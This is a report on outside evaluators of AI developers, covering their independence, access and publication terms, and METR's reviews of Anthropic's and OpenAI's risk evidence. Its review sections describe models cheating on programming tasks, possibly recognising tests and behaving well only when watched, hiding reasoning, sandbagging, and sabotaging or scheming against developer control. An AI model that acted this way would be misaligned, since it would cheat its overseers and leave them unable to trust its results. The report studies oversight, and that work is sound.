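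A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. When NPR asked about Accenture's two roles, Anthropic didn't respond, and Accenture pointed to press releases that didn't address the conflict. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic acknowledges the field's lack of settled standards for funding evaluators and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

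Goodfire sells tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. In November 2026 OpenAI named it one of its first four embedded assessors, alongside METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. OpenAI had earlier considered buying Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The price would have been more than four times the $1.25 billion valuation given in Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

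The report relies on people familiar with the talks. ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which summarises it, says the companies did not agree on an acquisition. Goodfire's leaders thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, also owns a small stake in Goodfire, after investing $1 million in 2025.

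Goodfire's shareholders therefore have reasons to keep OpenAI happy as a customer and possible buyer. A purchase is plausible, since OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, another company that tests AI systems. But Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Hiring a contractor to find problems in a model is fine. The ties would matter more if OpenAI cited Goodfire's work as independent proof that the model was safe.

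Apollo Research and Transluce will use tools and computing power that OpenAI provides, under the terms thezvi quotes. Stan Ventures, summarising OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), writes that OpenAI compensates outside assessors with funding or subsidised computing and never ties payment to favourable results. The promise is useful, but an assessor could still worry that it would lose the next job if its report were harsh.

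### Dependence without payment

An evaluator that developers don't pay can have the same worry. METR can pay its researchers from its $71 million, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model or the records of how a company trained it, because only the developer has them. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with nonpublic models and its free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies."

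Even an evaluator that isn't greedy can give in to this incentive. Suppose its staff believe a blunt report would cut their chance of being invited back from 90% to 60%, and that the next model will be far more dangerous than this one. They might sincerely conclude that softening a paragraph now is worth it to be invited back next year, but if they reason the same way every year, they will never write a blunt report.

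OpenAI's assessors write their reports with the prospect of further work with the company. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow a six-week assessment with a longer one in early 2027, with broader access to models and test results. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI, asked about the limits on the current agreements, said it expected to "deepen these relationships over time". OpenAI may well mean this as encouragement, but an assessor could reasonably wonder what might put that further work at risk.

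Anthropic similarly ranks outside evaluators at three levels, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Those at the bottom level, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Only METR is at the top level. An evaluator at the bottom level might write more tactful reports in the hope of moving up.

Unpaid evaluators may also have to accept the developer's terms. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. An evaluator can refuse, but then the public may get no outside report.

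Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. He wrote this in September, before Anthropic gave up its right to block reports from METR's embedded team. That change protects reports METR has already written but doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will let METR return.

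METR's record suggests that an evaluator can criticise a developer and still work with it. Anthropic brought METR's researchers inside the company five months after METR criticised its February risk report. But Anthropic and OpenAI badly needed credible outsiders after their security incidents, and a developer under less pressure might be less forgiving. Readers also can't see the criticisms that an evaluator decided to leave out.

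### Which remedies would help?

Kalkar and colleagues propose a central fund, from which an administrator would choose and pay reviewers. This is the closest AI proposal to the Gujarat system, and it would make the most difference to paid reviewers such as Accenture. The fund alone would make little difference to METR, which already refuses fees. It would also make little difference to other reviewers if developers still chose who received the money, since reviewers would still want to be chosen. The fund would also have to pay enough for a thorough review. Gujarat's auditors were paid enough to do the measurements properly, but if the fund paid for only two weeks' work on a problem that needs three months, reviewers would do only two weeks' work.

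Having a third party assign reviewers would help with both kinds of dependence. A reviewer who knows that the developer has no say in the next assignment has less reason to please it. But there are few candidates. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and only some of them can assess any particular danger. If three can test whether a model would help with biological weapons, and one of them has a contract with the developer, the administrator can choose at random from only two.

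The administrator would also have to assign the individual researchers, or at least limit the developer's objections to them. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of its assessors' teams, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. A company can reasonably reject a researcher who is a security risk, but it shouldn't be able to reject one for having written a harsh report. An administrator could ask for its reasons. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto Anthropic's choice of external reviewers, but Anthropic still makes the initial choice.

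Proposals for AI tend to neglect the repeat checks, which may have accounted for much of the effect in Gujarat. Suppose an evaluator reports on 400 test runs and misstates the outcome of 40. A second team that checks 20 of the runs at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one error. The second team should read the saved logs as well as rerun the tests, because a model can behave differently each time. Similarly, a second reviewer could judge a random section of a developer's argument without seeing the first reviewer's opinion. Both kinds of check require the developer to give a second team access, so the original agreement would need to include them.

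A bonus for accuracy is harder to copy, because nobody may ever learn how dangerous a model was. An administrator could instead train a hidden ability into some practice models and pay more to evaluators who found it. This would reward skill and effort, though an evaluator could do well on the practice models and still be lenient with a real client.

Duflo and colleagues didn't test rotation on its own. If four reviewers rotated yearly among four developers, each would return to the same developer every four years, so it would depend less on any one company's goodwill. But it would also spend part of each turn learning unfamiliar systems. The main benefit might be that the next reviewer could notice what the last one had missed or played down.

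Public registers are inexpensive but weak on their own, because a list of qualified organisations, such as the one California's new designations could produce, doesn't change who picks or pays the reviewer. A register would be more useful if developers had to enter each review when they commissioned it, including its scope and who was paying. Outsiders could then ask what had happened to a review that was never published.

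Developers could also make reviewers less dependent on them for access without waiting for a fund or a law. For example, before OpenAI reads Transluce's first assessment, it could sign a binding agreement that fixes the dates and access for a second. Transluce could then criticise OpenAI in the first assessment without worrying about losing access for the second.

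## What have outside reviewers found in companies' evidence?

Outside reviewers have mostly accepted companies' conclusions about their models but found serious faults in the evidence. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and agreed each time that the risk was low. In May 2026, it accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions but found that the company's evidence didn't establish it. In November, it thought Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold the company said it hadn't reached.

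### How METR grades a risk report

METR identifies the claims that the developer's argument depends on and grades each one. It assesses adequacy of information, meaning whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily fill, and analytical rigour, meaning whether the reasoning supports the claim. It also says whether it agrees with the claim, and can use evidence from outside the report, such as its own tests, to decide.

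Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring would catch a model that sabotages code. If the developer tested the monitoring on 500 planted cases but didn't report the results, METR would object to the information provided. If the monitoring caught 480 cases, but all 500 involved crude sabotage, METR would object to the reasoning, because a clever model would be subtler. METR might still agree with the claim if its own tests had shown that the model was too weak to sabotage anything.

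METR then ranks its objections. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue raises real doubt about one of the claims but does not change the conclusion. A critical issue is likely to change the conclusion.

METR ranks an objection as "critical" only if it makes METR doubt the main conclusion, so a bad argument for something METR already believes is ranked "significant" at worst. METR found no critical issues in October 2025, March 2026 or May 2026. But it wrote in May that without evidence from elsewhere, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information and ranked the issue as critical if the answers fell short.

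METR's verdict would not hold if certain facts about the model were false, so METR asks the developer to confirm them in an assurance checklist. It used one for OpenAI's GPT-5, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the version it gave Anthropic. These are the main items and the problem each one guards against.

| The developer confirms that | If this were false |
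|---|---|
| It didn't train the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous abilities | A low score might mean only that the model had learned to hide the ability |
| The model doesn't do unusually large amounts of computation between the words it writes | It could plan something without leaving a written trace |
| It didn't edit the model's written reasoning or train the model to make that reasoning look acceptable | Harmless-looking reasoning would be weak evidence of harmless intentions |
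| Nobody saw the model deliberately underperform during training, and the monitoring would have caught it | Test results might be far too low |
| METR's access is good enough to get roughly the best performance that the company has seen | METR would underestimate the model |
| The company knows of no other essential information about the model's dangerous abilities that METR lacks | METR could base its verdict on a misleading selection |

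The last item makes it harder for a company to leave a failed test out of its risk report, because the company would then have made a false statement as well as an omission. METR also asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. The public can't read the answers because METR wasn't able to publish them.

### October 2025: could Claude Opus 4 sabotage its developer?

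Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind partly as practice for later obligations. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, considered nine ways Claude Opus 4 might cause harm on its own initiative. For example, it could hide weaknesses in code to help future models, or poison their training data. They concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

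METR got the full text on August 20, 2025, along with a draft review by an Anthropic team that stress-tests the company's safety work. It also saw sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour and asked questions in writing and on calls.

The checklist soon proved useful. Anthropic first answered that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A large company can be wrong about how it trained its own model without anyone having lied.

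The correction was also relevant to METR's main disagreement. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so people reading that reasoning would notice a dangerous motive. METR replied that some misbehaviour might not need written reasoning. A model punished during training for admitting to cheating might learn to cheat without mentioning it.

METR thought that recognising a test could be simple enough for Opus 4 to do without writing it down. If so, the model might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it knew it was being tested. This was one of three significant issues left in the final review. METR also complained that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. For example, poisoning training data might be easy if the company took few precautions.

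A smaller objection concerned Anthropic's practice audits, in which its researchers trained a model to misbehave and then tested whether auditors could find the problem. The auditors succeeded, but METR found this unsurprising because the bad behaviour was common and easy to trigger. The result was weak evidence that they would catch something rare.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the final issues were new, so the drop isn't a precise measure of improvement. But Anthropic had changed its report in response to many of the objections, and added some details that METR had requested about how Opus 4 compared with other models.

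METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable. A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic review the text before publication. METR's informal understanding was that this review was meant to protect confidential information and that Anthropic had no say over METR's conclusions. Anthropic made no changes to the text.

### March 2026: a stronger model and weaker reassurance

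Anthropic made a similar argument about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR again read the complete report, including five passages Anthropic redacted from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, and listed six significant issues. METR had become uncertain about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

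METR had seen Opus 4.6 misbehave in ways that Anthropic's tests had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because the conditions differed. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than plotting against humanity, but tests that missed it might also have missed something worse.

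METR also thought Anthropic had done too little to establish what the model couldn't do. Anthropic's main evidence was a small staff survey, and METR focused on that survey in its next review.

Anthropic again revised its report in response, sending METR a new version six days after receiving its draft on February 25. The changes allowed METR to drop two significant and six minor issues. For example, the first version assumed that dangerous goals would arise mainly through reinforcement learning, and METR pointed out that other stages of training could also produce them. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommends the earlier one, because it shows what Anthropic wrote before anyone outside had corrected it.

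Anthropic's private answers eased some of METR's concerns and added to others. METR worried at first that the training tasks might reward a model for seeking power. It downgraded the issue to minor after Anthropic explained how it had scanned the tasks, even though the scan had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic also told METR about flaws in a published experiment on how well Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, which was reassuring, but the flaws made METR slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

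Anthropic could have vetoed this review. The company had METR rephrase one minor issue to reveal less about how training had changed between the two models. METR says the missing information wasn't important to any of its major conclusions.

### May 2026: sixteen employees and a 50% line

METR next reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. Its argument ran roughly as follows:

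1. Opus 4.6 can't fully automate the work of AI research, and isn't very close to doing so.
2. AI research is a good early warning for other fields, such as biology.
3. Therefore the risk from automated research in any field is very low.

Anthropic would normally have supported the first step with tests, but Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of them that the results could no longer rule anything out. The company relied instead on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it.

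The most reassuring answer that an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 employees would have chosen it if they thought the chance was 1%, but also if they thought it was 45%. Anthropic therefore could not tell from this answer whether an employee thought the outcome was very unlikely or almost as likely as not.

The survey's lowest answer covered any chance from 0% to 50%. Even if a larger survey had asked 1,600 employees and all of them had chosen that answer, Anthropic would have known only that each put the chance somewhere in that range. METR therefore ranked the answer scale as a significant issue and the sample size as a minor one. It suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage.

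Anthropic had written that the model's inability to replace an entry-level researcher was enough to consider the risk low, so it needed good evidence that the model couldn't do so. It hadn't argued that replacing such a researcher isn't a catastrophe, though that is true. Even if there were a 45% chance that the model could do it, several other things would have to go wrong before anyone got hurt.

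Five of the 16 participants initially chose a more alarming answer than the lowest one. Three thought a replacement within three months was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they either had a different or easier threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

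One of the five had never said so. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR's more accurate version was that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one didn't answer the question directly.

Checking unclear answers is reasonable, but Anthropic checked only the alarming ones, so it could correct only errors that made the model look too capable. If two of the 11 employees who gave reassuring answers had also misunderstood the question, nobody would have found out. Employees might also feel some pressure when a colleague messages them about an inconvenient answer. METR saw no reason to think the pressure had been strong, but it had read only summaries of the conversations.

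The survey's wording pointed in the same direction. At the start, staff read that the survey was one of Anthropic's main inputs for ruling in or out "ASL-4", the stricter safety level that a positive finding could have triggered. In the key table, they answered questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR called this a minor problem, although it would probably be unacceptable in a professional poll.

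METR had three other significant objections. It doubted that employees could answer such a question accurately, because its earlier research had shown that people have trouble judging AI's effect on their own work. Anthropic also gave no explicit argument that AI research would provide an early warning for biology or cybersecurity, and it considered only full automation. Research could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. METR therefore said it was uncertain whether the risk could be called low just because AI research was not fully automated.

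METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and by then customers had used the model for months without any credible reports of it automating a dangerous science. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had been limited to the evidence in Anthropic's report.

Months of uneventful public use can show that a company was right to release a model, but the company doesn't have that evidence when it decides whether to release it. Anthropic had to make that decision in February using the survey.

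METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review on April 27. The original covered the report as it stood. In the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would make clear that one person hadn't answered directly, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to the model's tools. Those corrections removed one significant and one minor issue, leaving four significant and three minor ones. Anthropic could correct its description of the survey, but fixing the answer scale would have required asking everybody again.

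Anthropic again held a general veto over publication but made no redactions. It let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, which was useful because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR said that in future it wanted to limit such veto rights to redacting sensitive information.

### October and November 2026: two reviews of the August report

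A blog analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that by August the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It had kept its rating for automated research at "low", but was noticeably less confident in it.

METR's October 20 review covered misalignment and was the lightest of the five. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They had agreed to the review before Anthropic promised, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and they didn't have that access. They could judge whether Anthropic's argument held together, but they couldn't check whether the company had described its tests accurately.

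Anthropic made eight claims in its argument, including that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped notice. The claim about misalignment relied partly on the same kind of behavioural testing that METR had criticised in its two earlier reviews of sabotage risk. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. After feedback from Anthropic, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its own method, but didn't change its conclusions.

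The November 5 review was much more thorough. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR assessed whether Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly caused by automated research. In May, METR had accused Anthropic of neglecting a similar possibility.

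METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the increase was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Since the threshold is a doubling, these numbers can't settle whether Anthropic had crossed it, let alone whether it had done so by July 15, the date that the risk report covered. METR called it plausible. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and said that the threshold looked already crossed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

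Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes three internal models that were better than anything the public had seen. An outsider with access to only the public models could have done the same calculation carefully and got a lower number.

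In May, METR had distrusted a staff survey that made the models look safe. It also distrusted later results that made them look alarming, from informal polls on Anthropic's Slack in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

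METR listed reasons why its estimate might be wrong. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR thought about 80% of the speed-up came from AI, but readers can do little to check this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up too. METR was allowed to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

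Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The timing suggests that the review had some influence, but Anthropic gave its own reasons, and co-founder Sam McCandlish had already said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

| Review | What METR could see | METR's conclusion | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025: sabotage by Opus 4 | Full report, internal review, answers in writing and in calls | Risk low | Review before publication; it made no changes |
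| March 12, 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Full report, draft internal review, written answers | Risk very low but not negligible; several claims weak | Veto and redaction; METR rephrased one issue |
| May 8, 2026: automated research | Extra internal evidence, survey questions, written answers | Risk very low, but the report didn't establish it | Veto and redaction; no redactions |
| October 20, 2026: misalignment | The internal report only | Risk low, with doubts about the method | Veto and redaction; no redactions |
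| November 5, 2026: automated research | Internal report, extensive data, interviews | Risk low, but threshold plausibly crossed | Redaction of anything non-public; heavy in the companion report on the pace of research |

### Outside checks on OpenAI's models

When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss in 2025, it asked outsiders to review a method rather than a whole argument. gpt-oss is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and train it further. Refusals offer little protection because a user can train them away. OpenAI therefore trained the model to be as dangerous as possible, as an attacker might, and checked whether it reached the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity.

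Few organisations outside the big developers could repeat such an expensive experiment. OpenAI instead spent several weeks sharing test records and training details with outside assessors, who recommended improvements. One of them, METR, published a summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's response that October. OpenAI adopted some of the advice and changed the final training process. It also published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to do the same with its reviewers' recommendations.

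The assessors still depended on OpenAI's training runs. They could see, for example, that the company had trained the model on too few biology problems, and they could recommend more. But they couldn't find out for themselves how dangerous the model would become with better training.

METR also tests models before release. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on June 26, 2026, the time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

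Scoring can make such a difference because models that cheat often do so on tasks they can't easily finish honestly. Suppose a model attempts 20 very long tasks, solves 6, cheats on 8 and fails 6. If cheating counts as failure, it succeeds 30% of the time and these tasks are beyond its time horizon. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds 70% of the time and its time horizon is longer than any of them.

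Neither score is obviously right. Counting an answer as a success when the model found the answer key exaggerates its ability, because the model hasn't shown that it could do the work. But it might have been able to if the key had been better hidden, so counting the answer as a failure may underestimate it. A developer could honestly report whichever figure it preferred. METR reported both, which was the most useful choice.

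OpenAI had to approve METR's post about Sol. Under sample contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025, an assessor must submit its work for written approval before publishing. OpenAI's confidential information includes anything that the assessor produces using an unreleased model, which can include the assessor's own test results. OpenAI says it uses its approval to check confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has let METR, Apollo Research and others publish.

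### Evidence that reviewers never saw

METR has often agreed with Anthropic for reasons other than Anthropic's argument. In October 2025 it relied partly on Opus 4's limited capabilities, and in March and May 2026 on a record of public use without incident. Neither reason will be available for much longer in the cases that matter most, because newer models are much more capable, and the unreleased models that Anthropic's August report also covered have no record of public use.

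Better methods would help, but the field has few. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" companies' claims is premature. There are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims about risk that a reviewer could clearly prove or disprove. A good reviewer can identify a gap in an argument, as METR did in May, without knowing how to fix it.

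The reviews also can't show that a company disclosed everything relevant. METR chose its own questions, but Anthropic supplied most of the non-public evidence and nearly all of the answers. In October 2025, for example, METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from its earlier models to Opus 4, so it had to either trust the figures or do without them.

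METR tried to check Anthropic's checklist answers against what employees knew. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, who said nothing that substantially contradicted the company. If one in 20 employees had known about a failed test that Anthropic left out, interviewing one employee at random would have had a 5% chance of reaching someone who knew. METR would have needed 14 such interviews for a slightly better than even chance.

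Sometimes the company itself doesn't know that a safeguard has failed. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons, and retroactively raised its rating of that risk. METR hadn't reviewed the weapons sections of the February report. Even if it had, and had asked whether the classifiers were working, Anthropic's staff could have sincerely said yes. METR would have had to examine the system itself to discover the gap.

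## What can evaluators working inside a company see and publish?

Evaluators who work inside a company can see how it trains its models and how its staff use them before release. How much they can publish depends on their agreement with the company. At Anthropic, six METR researchers have nearly the same access as the company's own risk assessors and don't need its permission to publish. OpenAI gives four outside groups narrower access. At least one of them can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the group can establish it independently.

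Until recently, developers brought in outside evaluators only after training, shortly before a public launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. At that stage, they can put thousands of questions to the finished model, but can't see what behaviour the company rewarded in training, what the model did while employees were using it, or why managers chose one test over another. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, says a model may let testers shut it down only because its developer trained it to do well on shutdown tests, and that an evaluator needs the training data to find out.

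Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

1. Training didn't reward the model for undermining its developer's control.
2. Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
3. The model never tried it while employees were using it.
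4. If the model reasoned about doing it, somebody would notice.

A visitor can check the second claim, though not very well. Checking the others requires training records, logs of internal use, and access to the monitoring system.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial of deeper access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR assessed the companies rather than a particular release, so it could consider models that the public might never use.

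METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report that followed. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments.

But any company could leave without public notice before it approved the use of its information. Four companies stayed, and readers can't know whether a fifth began the process, saw something alarming in its private report and left. The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.

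METR says that its need for good relationships with developers influenced its offer of a silent exit and its decisions about which redactions to contest. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, which a careful writer might have done anyway. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies, which is a loss because a regulator would want to know which had the weakest safeguards.

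METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work on site at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. In that respect the terms were worse than those of the Frontier Risk Report, even though the researchers could look directly at OpenAI's systems.

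### The September pledges and what followed

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace of AI progress. Clubic reports that embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that OpenAI would follow. He promised evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord, agreeing to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could probably keep that agreement while showing outsiders much less than an employee can see.

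In the negotiations over access, companies worried that evaluators would pass their secrets to rivals. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication, but that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks.

Anthropic announced its arrangements on October 15. The six METR researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools, and employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The researchers cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, but Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture details, after internal approval, when they are really important.

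METR now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so leaks are a plausible concern. Anthropic addresses this by separating METR's embedded team from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. According to Infobae, METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. How much this protects readers depends on the categories. Anthropic gives details of computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, and if the categories cover those, redactions could still remove important evidence.

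SecureBio and Accenture have less freedom. Anthropic says newer partners start with less access and fewer publication rights until they show they can do the work and keep information confidential. SecureBio published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report. Accenture and Faculty are due to attack the models as an adversary would, assess their alignment and test their safeguards.

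On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It offered them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each group gets only what OpenAI and the group agree it needs for its task.

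The table follows the descriptions that the companies and evaluators have given.

| Evaluator | Task | People and time | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; length unclear | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, with three excluded categories | Its findings without approval, subject to redactions in fixed categories |
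| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report | A single review | What Anthropic provides for that review | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Accenture and Faculty at Anthropic | Adversarial tests, alignment and safeguards | Early stage | Less than METR | Less than METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people; four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training records, test results, monitoring and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
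| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Length unclear | Checkpoints, samples of the model's work and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI says reports will follow; detailed terms unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Selected models, tests, results, safety-case documents and staff | Its assessment, but no results about internal-only models |
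| Goodfire at OpenAI | Finding and fixing problems during training | Length unclear | The inner workings of models | Some findings as the work proceeds; it reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its access is limited to agreed claims and to particular models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names.

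OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact evidence because it is confidential, but not because the conclusion it supports is embarrassing. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot.

### An employee mentions a dropped test

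An engineer might tell an evaluator over lunch that her team had planned to test whether a new model would sabotage its successor's training, but that her manager dropped the test after the model did badly in a trial run. The manager may have wanted to avoid a bad result, or the test may have had a bug that the engineer never heard about.

At Anthropic, she could talk to METR's embedded team as freely as to a colleague. METR could look for the trial run in the company's internal tools, ask the manager about it, and publish what it found. Anthropic might be able to remove some details of how it trained the model, if they fell into a category set in advance, but it couldn't block the report.

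SecureBio would be in a weaker position than METR if it learned of a dropped virology test, because it would need Anthropic's approval to publish anything about the test. SecureBio's own rules don't let developers redact unfavourable findings, so a serious disagreement might leave the public with no report. Accenture's rights are also more limited than METR's, and it might face a similar problem.

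At OpenAI, Apollo would first have to check whether the engineer was on the list of employees it could talk to. If she wasn't, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, as Boise State Public Radio reported. That makes it hard for her to report the dropped test in confidence.

If she was on the list, Apollo could hear her full account but couldn't publish it on her word alone. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI must formally confirm a fact, or Apollo must establish it independently, before Apollo can publish it. Apollo might find the trial run among the test results it had access to, if the run involved one of the agreed models and fell within the agreed period.

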